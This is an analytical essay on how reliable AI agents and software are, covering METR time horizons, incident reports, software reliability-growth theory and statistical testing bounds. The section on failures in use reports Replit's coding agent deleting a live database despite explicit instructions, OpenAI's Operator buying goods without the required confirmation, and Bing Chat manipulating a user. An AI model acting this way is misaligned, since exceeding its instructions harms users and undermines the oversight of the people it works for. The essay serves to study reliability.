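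For GPT-5, a model from August 2025, METR's figures were task lengths of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Users who needed the higher success rate would have to limit the model to tasks less than a fifth as long, and it would still fail on one in five of the longest of these.

The curve can be written as

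odds of success = (h / t)^k

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures give a k of about 0.81. With that value, the curve reaches 90% success at tasks of about 9 minutes and 99% at about 30 seconds.

The last two numbers are extrapolations, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take people 2 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in this range, where a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot.

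Still, the gap need not last long for any given task. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability, and expects the same at higher levels. If horizons double about every four months, a rough calculation suggests that the 80% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon in about ten months, and the 99% horizon will reach it in nearly three years. For software tasks like METR's, this is more encouraging than the doubts expressed in the essay about reaching 99.9%, but it depends on the trend continuing and on a part of the curve that nobody has measured well.

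Estimated time horizons for newer models are longer and much less certain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason for the uncertainty is a shortage of long tasks with reliable measurements of how long people take. The task set that METR introduced with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Using the new set also raised the estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model was the same. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times could shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change the doubling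 time.

METR published a larger set of tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal does not give the success rate for the week-long tasks. If it is 50%, as in METR's usual trend figures, the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time are much shorter.

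### Work outside the tests

METR's older tasks come with complete instructions, require no knowledge of the organisation, and have results that a program can check. Much of the work people want to delegate to agents isn't like this, and agents do worse on it.

The November update includes some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own office to six models, including the two that lead its index of general capability. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for employees, Hong (2026) writes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

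Even when AI agents succeed, they often have human help. Fortune (2026) reported in September that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A success rate that includes these tasks measures how well agents perform with human help, so it can be a good reason to give people agents but not to let agents run overnight unsupervised.

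In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that, at 80% success, benchmark scores imply time horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Faisal reports Naam's estimates of the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, so the horizons implied by benchmarks would be around nine and six hours. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because the longer figures are extrapolated from an index of capability rather than measured by METR, and some internal failures may come from employees asking an agent for something impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But even if Naam has overstated the gap fivefold, benchmarks still suggest that agents can do tasks several times longer than those they can reliably do at these companies.

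### Can anyone tell beforehand which tasks will fail?

The idea that a more capable model can be less dependable had already appeared in a 2024 *Nature* paper that Rabanser and colleagues cite, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. A lower success rate matters less if people can predict which tasks a model will fail and do those themselves.

Models fail more often on tasks that take people many hours than on tasks that take minutes, so users can reduce failures by giving an agent the easier tasks. Human completion time is a poor guide for choosing between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could learn a lot from one trial run of a task in the first two groups, but almost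 nothing from the human time, which is much the same for all three. Choosing the shorter task also hardly helps between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian's curve is flat.

The alternative is to ask the agent how confident it is that it succeeded. In the Princeton study, the best of the 15 agents was more confident about a success than about a failure three times out of four, and the worst were little better than chance. Both calibration and discrimination get somewhat worse on GAIA's harder tasks, so an agent's confidence tends to be least useful on the tasks where a user would most want it. Agents also give these ratings only after they finish the work.

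If an agent has a discrimination score of 0.75, a company could let the agent's most confident answers through and send the rest to staff. This would catch more mistakes than checking at random, but not all of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an uncaught mistake would do. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

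### Failures in use

Published incidents, several of which Rabanser and colleagues collected, show how agents fail outside tests. The failure rate can't be calculated from these incidents because nobody publishes the number of uses that went well.

In July 2025, an AI coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite explicit instructions not to. This was a safety failure in the study's narrow sense, because the agent broke a rule and the damage was severe. A high success rate on programming tasks would not have revealed this risk, because a test that counts completed tasks scores both a deleted database and a misspelt variable as zero. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, failed in the same way but did less damage. It spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a newspaper columnist without the confirmation it should have asked for.

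Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a discount for a family funeral up to 90 days after buying his ticket. The airline refused his claim because its policy did not allow refunds after travel. He took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, where it argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that he should have checked the information elsewhere. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues count this as a failure of predictability, since nothing in the answer suggested that it might be wrong. The chatbot may well have been consistent. If it gave every customer the same wrong answer, it would have scored perfectly on outcome consistency, and the airline could have owed damages to more customers.

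During its preview in 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat invented facts and became hostile in long conversations, and in one case it tried to persuade a user to leave his wife. Testing it only in short conversations would not have revealed these problems. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five replies, a length at which the chatbot behaved better.

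## Why prefer techniques and software that are already well established?

Most new products go through a period in which users run into faults that the makers missed. Microsoft, for example, learned from users how Bing Chat behaves in long conversations. The main reason to choose an established product is that other people have already been through this period and the makers have repaired the faults they found. How much protection that gives depends on how many faults there were, how long the product has been in use, and whether its makers can remove a fault once somebody finds it, which is difficult with neural networks.

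### What counts as well established

German law has a more exact vocabulary for this than most engineering does. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the licensing of a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and it distinguished three levels of technical requirement. Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*, explains them for IT security:

- *Generally accepted rules of technology* are methods that have stood the test of practice and that most experts accept. They need not be the best available. The idea comes from building law, and there is a presumption, which anyone may rebut, that technical standards such as DIN's belong here.
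- The *state of the art* is the most effective technique on the market, even if most practitioners have not adopted it yet.
- The *state of science and technology* is the latest scientific knowledge, whether or not anybody can yet build or buy what it calls for.

BAFU's *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a Swiss legal opinion, similarly sorts technical clauses by how widespread the technique is. A successful method usually starts in research, reaches the market and ends up as common practice.

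"Well established" corresponds to the level of generally accepted rules, but the boundary between that level and the state of the art is blurry. According to the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, people can determine the state of the art from existing standards or from models proven in practice. The EU AI Act's phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art" combines wording from both levels.

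The strictest of the three levels depends least on a record of use. According to *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Atomic Energy Act allows a reactor to be licensed only if the operator takes every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. This mainly requires operators to keep up with what is known about dangers, so it need not count against proven techniques. An operator could presumably meet the standard with an old type of valve, as long as nobody has since discovered that the valve cracks.

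A proven technique is one whose behaviour people know from long use, documented failures and corrections. Age and popularity are not enough by themselves, because a method or brand can have a long record while the model in use has a short one. Researchers have used neural networks to read handwritten digits since the late 1980s, so the method in the car park barrier is old, but the barrier company may have trained its model last month. Similarly, hundreds of millions of people may use a chatbot whose maker replaces the underlying model every few months.

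### Use finds the big faults first

Some faults cause failures often and others hardly ever. If developers repair each fault after it causes a failure, they tend to remove the frequent ones first. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show how this affects a program's reliability, using test records from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the program had run for 6,380 units of time and its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 units and the estimate was 1,054. The total running time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini report seeing these diminishing returns consistently in their work.

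The best-known evidence on rare faults is Edward Adams's 1984 analysis of faults in IBM software. Littlewood and Strigini write that about a third of them caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Ladkin (2005) gives the same figure in *Taking Software Seriously* and adds that the data came from customers' reports between 1975 and 1980.

Ladkin takes the third to be a share of the reports, and concludes that statistical testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of failures. This is probably too pessimistic, because if a third of the *faults* are that rare, they cause far less than a third of the failures any one customer suffers. In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) draw the opposite lesson from Adams, that a small proportion of the hidden faults causes most failures in operation. If they are right, early use removes the faults that cause most failures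 but leaves many very rare faults in place.

Popular software has an advantage even with very rare faults. A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years on one machine will cause about two a year across 10,000 machines. A customer can therefore receive a repair for a failure they would almost certainly never have seen. It is less clear whether they should install it, because repairs can introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad repair can do, and that running the repaired program for a long time without trouble seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it.

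A long list of corrected faults can also be a good sign. Fenton and Neil describe data from two releases of a large commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later caused almost no trouble in operation. Those modules had probably been tested thoroughly, though the researchers had no figures on testing effort to confirm it. A buyer who chooses the product with the shorter bug list may well choose the one that has had less testing.

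### A limit on what remains

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, of the London firm Adelard, turned this reasoning into a formula. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, start with a single fault that would cause failures at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it stays hidden for T hours is e^(−λT), the same formula as for a system that survives without failing. If it has shown itself, the makers have removed it and it does no more harm. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after T hours is therefore

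λ × e^(−λT)

If λ is large, the fault has almost certainly gone. If λ is small, the fault is probably still there but hardly matters. The worst case lies between the two. The derivative with respect to λ is e^(−λT) × (1 − λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T, and putting this value back gives a maximum of

1/(eT)

where e is about 2.718. After 100,000 hours of use, the contributions look like this:

| The fault would cause a failure once in | Chance that it is still there | Expected failures per hour |
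|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | practically zero | practically zero |
| 10,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.000000005 |
| 100,000 hours | 37% | 0.0000037 |
| 1 million hours | 90% | 0.0000009 |
| 10 million hours | 99% | 0.0000001 |

No fault can contribute more than the one in the middle row, whatever its rate. A program that began with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

N/(eT)

With 10 faults and 100,000 hours, this is about 3.7 failures per 100,000 hours, or one in 27,000 hours. A popular product can accumulate that time quickly, since 100 machines reach 100,000 hours in six weeks. But very strict requirements remain out of reach. A program with 10 faults would need about 3.7 billion hours of use to reach the airliner figure of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

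Surprisingly, the formula requires no record of how often the program failed, but it does require N, the number of faults at the start, which nobody knows exactly. Ladkin and three other specialists agreed in 2004 that good current practice left fewer than one defect per thousand lines of code. The best results he knew of came from the company Praxis, which left 0.04 per thousand lines, or 4 faults, in a smart card project of 100,000 lines. A program of the same length written to the ordinary good standard could have up to 100. With 100 faults, the bound after equal use is 25 times as high, so a long record makes up only slowly for less careful work.

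The result rests on three assumptions:

- Removing one fault does not change how often the others cause failures.
- The mix of inputs stays the same, so each fault keeps its rate.
- The makers find and correct a fault as soon as it causes its first failure.

Real projects break all three assumptions, and Bishop and Bloomfield work out the effect of each. If a repair introduces a new fault, the operating time for that fault is counted from the repair, which makes little difference in the long run. If it takes d failures to track down each fault, the bound is d times as high. When the program is used in a new way, it is like a new program on inputs it hasn't yet processed, so the failure rate jumps and then declines again.

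Bishop and Bloomfield also compared the bound with failure data. In an experiment with a stable mix of inputs and 31 known faults, most intervals between failures were longer than the bound required, and the one that fell far short came from a faulty correction. Tropico-R, a telephone exchange, sometimes did ten or more times better than the bound, but performed poorly at times after long use, apparently when new exchanges with different configurations came into service. These comparisons tested the theory under easier conditions than a buyer would face. For the telephone exchange, they set N at one and a half times the number of faults eventually found, whereas a buyer has to estimate N beforehand.

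The bound assumes the worst case, in which all the faults have the same, most damaging rate. The rates of real faults vary widely, and Bishop and Bloomfield expect the bound to be too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten for most software. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derives a less pessimistic bound from the spread of rates that earlier research suggests.

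### Can a neural network earn this kind of record?

Suppose the barrier's model reads an 8 as a B when dirt lands on one part of the plate. The mistake comes from millions of numbers, called *weights*, that training has adjusted together, rather than from a wrong line of code, so it isn't clear how many faults this is. If every misread photograph counts as a separate fault, N may run into the billions. With a billion faults and 100,000 hours, the bound is about 3,700 failures an hour, which exceeds the number of cars in the car park.

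Bishop and Bloomfield, who were not writing about neural networks, consider the extreme case of a program with infinitely many infinitely small faults. Testing and correction leave its failure rate unchanged, because each repair removes only one fault and the next failure comes from another. A developer who adds each misread plate to a list of exceptions is in roughly this position.

The developer can instead group the mistakes, counting one fault for dirty plates, one for foreign plates and one for low sun. N is then perhaps a few dozen, but the other assumptions fail. Retraining the model on more foreign plates may lower its error rate on them from 4% to 1%, but the formula requires zero. Retraining also changes weights that the model uses for domestic plates, so removing one fault may alter the rates of others. The makers of a model also rarely correct a mistake as soon as it happens.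 They collect mistakes for months and then release a new version, which has no track record of its own.

So the N/(eT) argument does not apply to the model, which does not improve just by being in service. If the company never changes the weights, the model will be as bad at foreign plates in its tenth year as in its first. But people learn more about where it goes wrong, and they can use that knowledge to call the attendant in time. The record is also a direct measurement of how often the model fails on the inputs it has received, and it does not depend on a theory about faults.

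The argument still holds for much of the rest of the system. The program that looks up permits, the database and the library that does the network's arithmetic are ordinary software, with faults that programmers can find and remove one at a time. A developer who chooses mature versions of these gets the full benefit and has fewer places to look when something goes wrong.

### Do reused parts contain fewer faults?

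If use removes faults, modules taken from earlier systems should contain fewer faults than new ones. Richard Selby tested this in *Enabling Reuse-Based Software Development of Large-Scale Systems* (2005) with 2,954 modules from 25 NASA systems of 3,000 to 112,000 lines. On average, 32% of a project's software came from earlier systems, with or without changes. Selby divided the modules into four groups: reused without revision, reused with less than 25% of the code revised, reused with 25% or more revised, and new.

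Modules reused without revision had the fewest faults, both in total and per line, and took the least effort to correct. Heavily revised modules took the most effort of the four groups to locate and correct faults, more even than modules written from scratch. A plausible reason is that whoever revises a module has to understand another programmer's assumptions to avoid breaking them.

Mohagheghi, Conradi and colleagues found a similar advantage in *An Empirical Study of Software Reuse vs. Defect-Density and Stability* (2004), which used the defect records of a large telecoms system at Ericsson. Components shared by several products had fewer defects for their size than components that belonged to one product, and programmers changed the shared components less between releases. A larger share of their defects were in the most severe category, but fewer were found after delivery. The researchers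 attribute this to Ericsson giving these defects priority, which makes sense when one defect affects several products.

Neither study shows that use itself made the modules better, because neither assigned modules to reuse at random. In the NASA data, the modules that programmers reused unchanged were small and had few connections with other modules, so they would probably have had fewer faults anyway. At Ericsson, programmers knew that a component would serve several products and may have taken more care over it. The cause may not matter much to a developer who is only choosing a module, but it matters to one who hopes that reusing a large, highly connected module will make it dependable.

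Combining good components can also produce a bad system. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026), a keynote by the software engineer Mary Shaw, describes a 1995 attempt by David Garlan and colleagues to build a system from components designed for reuse. The components expected different message formats, and several were written to control the program's main loop, which only one can do. Their developers had documented them in good faith but had not realised that these features would conflict with anything. Shaw also describes a maintainer of software for measuring semiconductor wafers who changed some internal data and got complaints from other teams, who had come to depend on that data without telling him. In an old system like this one, even repairing a fault can cause a failure if other programs already compensate for it.

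### People, tools and simple models

People already know how an established technique tends to fail. Textbooks describe the usual mistakes, tools exist to detect them, and a company can hire people who have experience with them. Littlewood and Strigini give the lack of such knowledge as one reason software is so hard to make dependable, because engineers often use it for radically new systems that can't benefit much from earlier successful designs.

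Much of this knowledge is not written down. Shaw once visited a chemical company that had moved its monitoring to a central control room and found that it had less control over the plant than expected. Experienced operators had been catching problems early on their rounds by noticing a new smell or a change in a sound, which they could not do from the control room. Such knowledge is also lost when people leave. According to Shaw, Ford is trying to hire back senior engineers after replacing people with AI. A thirty-year-old program whose developers have all retired may have an excellent record and still be a risky choice, because nobody is left who can repair it.

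Older techniques also tend to be simpler. A thermostat that uses a strip of two metals that bends as it warms can fail in only a few ways, far fewer than a software thermostat. Littlewood and Strigini grant that building a system purely in hardware may force its designers to keep it simple, though it will then do less. They add that an equally complex hardware design may be as hard to check as the software, so the benefit comes from the simplicity.

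The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that when data consist of meaningful, well-structured features, such as a table of ages and convictions, complicated models often have no significant advantage over simple ones. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts new arrests about as accurately, and anyone can read the rules and object to one, such as the one about sex.

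This reason applies even without a track record, because a person who can read the whole model knows what it will do with inputs it has never received. Nobody can yet do this for a neural network.

Later research has challenged the claim about accuracy. For years, the best methods for tables were ensembles of decision trees, a technique from around 2000. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) still found them ahead of deep learning on medium-sized tables. Then *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. It beat all earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows, and in classification it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest older methods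 tuned for four hours. Results are more mixed on *TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025), a continually updated benchmark, where pretrained models excel on small tables but tree ensembles are still strong contenders overall.

A developer can therefore no longer assume that the established method is also the most accurate. But these results only partly bear on Rudin's argument, because an ensemble of hundreds of trees is well established and no easier to read than a neural network. TabPFN is mostly an alternative to other models that nobody can inspect. A court or a hospital needs to know how much accuracy it would lose by using rules that people can read. The rules are probably the better choice if the loss is one case in a thousand, but probably not if it is one patient in twenty, in which case the hospital will have to find other evidence that the model is safe.

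### When everybody uses the same thing

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to a configuration file. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, including many at hospitals, banks and airlines, and estimates of the damage exceed $5 billion. The company found the error within hours, Shaw writes, but staff had to restart many of the machines by hand, which took days. CrowdStrike first explained, in essence, that it had validated the code in February, the code had run well for months, and the new release was only data.

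The outage exposes two weaknesses of an established product. Its track record applied to its code but not to the file that arrived that night, and because it was popular, all its customers failed at once. The second weakness is easy to overlook because no single customer can see it. If 1,000 hospitals each ran their own software and lost it for ten days a year, at different times, switching to a popular product that fails for one day a year would cut each hospital's downtime by 90%. But they would all lose their software on the same day, so no hospital could take another's patients.

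So the choice can be right for each hospital and still create a risk for the country that nobody intended. Hospitals can reduce that risk by keeping a fallback that shares nothing with the main system, such as paper forms. The supplier can also reduce it by sending an update to a few customers first and waiting before releasing it to the rest. Waiting is risky for security software, because an update may protect against an attack already under way, but even an hour's delay would let a supplier notice that the first thousand machines had crashed.

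Switching to a language model from another supplier may help less than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Suppose a bank has two models check each decision, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1% of cases. If the second model fails on half the cases that the first gets wrong, both are wrong in 5% of cases, and when they also give the same wrong answer, the bank gets no warning.

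Popular software also attracts attackers, because compromising it can give them access to many systems. In 2024, someone hid a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, after spending over two years gaining its maintainer's trust. Later that year, attackers inserted cryptocurrency-mining software into four releases of Ultralytics, a widely used image recognition package.

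XZ's popularity also helped to expose the back door. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking half a second longer than usual and found the back door before it reached the stable versions of the major Linux systems. A home-made compression tool would have attracted fewer attackers, but nobody like Freund would have been looking at it. People still running an older version of XZ were safe, which seems to be a reason to wait before installing anything new. But waiting is dangerous when the new version fixes a hole that attackers already know about. A sensible policy is to install security fixes quickly and let new features wait.

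### The price of waiting

If everyone insisted on a track record, no new technique could acquire one, and people would continue to bear the failures of the old technique. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons are known to make quite a lot of mistakes, so a robot of only moderate dependability would often lower the risk. Holding such a robot back until it had the track record of an aircraft computer would lead to deaths it could have prevented.

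A new method that looks better can still be a worse choice than an established one. Suppose an established method causes 10 serious errors a year across 20 hospitals. A new one will probably cause only 4, but there is a one in five chance that it has a hidden flaw and will cause 40. The expected number is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 11.2 a year, so switching every hospital at once is slightly worse than keeping the established method, even though the new one is four times as likely to be better as to be worse.

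The calculation is different for a trial at one hospital. If the flaw exists, that hospital would have two errors a year instead of one every two years. That is 1.5 extra errors a year, and the increase should be noticeable fairly soon. If there is no flaw, all 20 hospitals can switch and avoid 6 errors every year from then on, so the longer they delay the trial, the more of that benefit they lose.

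Lawyers also allow for this in their account of how techniques age. The sequence that Schmitz quotes from the German IT security association TeleTrusT has one more stage after common practice, in which a measure loses its recognition and nobody may use it any longer.

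## How much trouble-free use does it take to prove a system reliable?

Suppose one hospital tries the new method and has no serious errors for a year. This is weak evidence, because hospitals using the established method average one such error every two years, so 61% of years would have none. The hospital would need six clean years to show convincingly that the new method is better. Ruling out a high error rate takes much less time, so 18 clean months would be enough to rule out the hidden flaw, which would cause two serious errors a year.

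### The rule of three

Both periods follow from the formula for a constant failure rate, e^(−λT). Engineers commonly ask for a record so good that a system with a rate of λ or worse would produce it at most 5% of the time. Solving

e^(−λT) = 0.05

gives λT = ln 20, which is very nearly 3. The system therefore has to run without failure for

T ≈ 3/λ

before anyone can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below λ. Unlike Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, this rule gives no credit for repairs, but it also doesn't require a guess at the number of faults.

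For a system that responds to separate demands, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability of failure on demand. The same steps show that n demands without a failure support a claim that p is below about 3/n.

A single failure raises the required time by 58%, to about 4.74/λ, because the chance of seeing at most one failure is e^(−λT) × (1 + λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 4.74. With three failures, the required time is 7.75/λ.

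| Claim, at 95% confidence | Use needed with no failures | Use needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 bad conversation in 100 | 300 conversations | 474 conversations |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 435 million miles |
| Fewer than 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours |

The tester has to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. Extending a 300-conversation test to 474 if there is one failure gives the chatbot a second chance to pass, so a chatbot that fails 1% of the time would pass about 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

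The first row describes a typical chatbot trial, which can prove little. After 300 clean conversations, the failure probability could still be as high as just under 1%, which would mean almost 1,000 bad conversations a day for a service that handles 100,000. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 conversations would pass the same trial 74% of the time.

The second row is the best-known example, from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to safety* (2016). The figure of 1.09 was roughly the American death rate for human drivers at the time. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles, which would show only that they are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are 20% better takes about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the cars about 44, and a smaller gap could easily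 be due to chance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before such cars go on sale.

The 3 billion hours in the third row equal about 340,000 years of operation by a single unit. A fleet of 10,000 units would still have to run for 34 years without a failure.

### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

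They also examined whether engineers could avoid the wait by extrapolating from the effect of earlier repairs. In an earlier experiment with six programs, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

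Systems that rarely have to act and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years shrink to about 16 months. A chatbot for a small office has some of this advantage, since a developer can generate thousands of conversations in an hour. But somebody still has to judge the answers, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking a result often takes much longer than producing it.

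Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean record reveals about the future. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, they found that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for a further t hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. A good record for the developer's methods adds only limited assurance. If n earlier projects all met their reliability targets, and the observer again had no prior knowledge, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is encouraging but far below the confidence that an aircraft computer requires.

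Very reliable software may still be possible. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for such a claim comes from many copies in service, so it is available only after people already depend on the product. It is more practical to design the wider system so that no single program has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow safety-critical software to be assigned a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand. Demonstrating that figure takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further protection needed.

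### Starting with some confidence

The rule of three considers only a car's mileage. But a company has tested the brakes, run simulations and checked the emergency stop long before the car goes on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to count this earlier evidence. Strigini co-wrote the paper, so its method continues his earlier work more than it contradicts it.

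Bayesian inference starts with a set of beliefs, called the *prior*, and revises them as evidence comes in. It gives the probability that the system's failure rate is below the limit. Classical confidence, which is often mistaken for this probability, only describes how surprising the system's record would be if the rate were above the limit.

A Bayesian analysis normally starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When failures are rare, these probabilities strongly affect the result, and many are arbitrary. *Conservative Bayesian inference* lets engineers state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% confident the car meets its design goal. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable conclusion among all those that fit this statement.

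For a record without deaths, the least favourable prior is easy to describe. If the car meets its goal, it only just does so, with a rate of ε. If it doesn't, its rate is barely above the permitted rate p, where it is hardest to tell apart from an acceptable car. When the engineers' initial confidence is θ, their confidence after n clean miles is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

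Suppose the goal is a car with a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If engineers start out 90% confident that the car meets this goal, they need about 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is no worse than human drivers. That is a quarter of the classical requirement. If they start at 50%, they need 273 million miles, almost exactly the classical figure, and at 10% they need about 476 million. At 95% they need none, so a regulator would do well to examine where the initial confidence came from before looking at the mileage.

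One death greatly increases the mileage needed. The method needs a lower limit on the death rate, because even perfect software can't prevent a burst tyre, and Zhao and colleagues give 10⁻¹⁵ per mile as an example. After a death, the least favourable prior places the good cars at this limit, where a death would be almost impossible, so it is strong evidence that the car is a bad one. Engineers who began at 90% then need about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. This seems too cautious, since hardly anyone believes that real cars are so safe. With a lower limit of 10⁻¹¹, they would need about 710 million.

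Justifying the 90% is a more serious difficulty. Zhao and colleagues suggest finding out how many similar systems that passed similar checks later proved sound. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no other evidence would need eight such systems, all of which met the goal. But the goal here is one death per 9 billion miles, so nobody could confirm from mileage that even one of the eight had met it. The initial confidence must therefore come mostly from analysis and simulation, for instance of a simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop without machine learning. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, one of the researchers acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on people's initial confidence.

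### What the rule takes for granted

The rule of three assumes that the system and its operating conditions stay the same, that the trials are independent, and that somebody notices every failure. AI products often break all of these assumptions.

If a company replaces its model every four months, each version has little time to build up a record. A chatbot with 100,000 conversations a day has 12 million in that time, and if none went wrong, they would support a failure probability below one in 4 million per conversation. An office with 50 conversations a day has only 6,000, which would support a probability below one in 2,000. Frequent replacement is therefore a much bigger problem for small and specialised users than for the makers of popular products.

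Combining the records of several versions does not solve this unless there is reason to think the new version is at least as good as the earlier ones. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that using earlier versions' data in this way is likely to be infeasible for machine-learning software, because people cannot explain the models well enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) is a little more hopeful, and describes methods that carry some confidence across a change if the engineers can argue that it was an improvement. For a retrained neural network, that argument would itself have to rest largely on tests.

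The conditions of use can change even when the model does not. People who find a chatbot good at planning holidays may start asking it about visas, and its record on hotels and museums is little evidence of how reliable those answers will be.

Tests can easily fail to be independent. If 300 test conversations are ten rewordings each of 30 questions, and the rewordings nearly always succeed or fail together, they provide about as much evidence as 30 independent conversations, and the bound on the failure rate is 10% instead of 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this problem and shows that a few failures can allow confidence in the required rate to keep growing towards certainty. This is plausibly because an unbroken run of successes may only mean that the tests were all alike, and a few failures among the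 successes are evidence against that.

Unnoticed failures weaken the bound. If users report only one bad answer in ten, the bound is ten times higher, so 300 conversations without a complaint are compatible with a failure probability of up to 10%. This is a particular problem for language models because a wrong answer can look just like a right one, as with Air Canada's chatbot.

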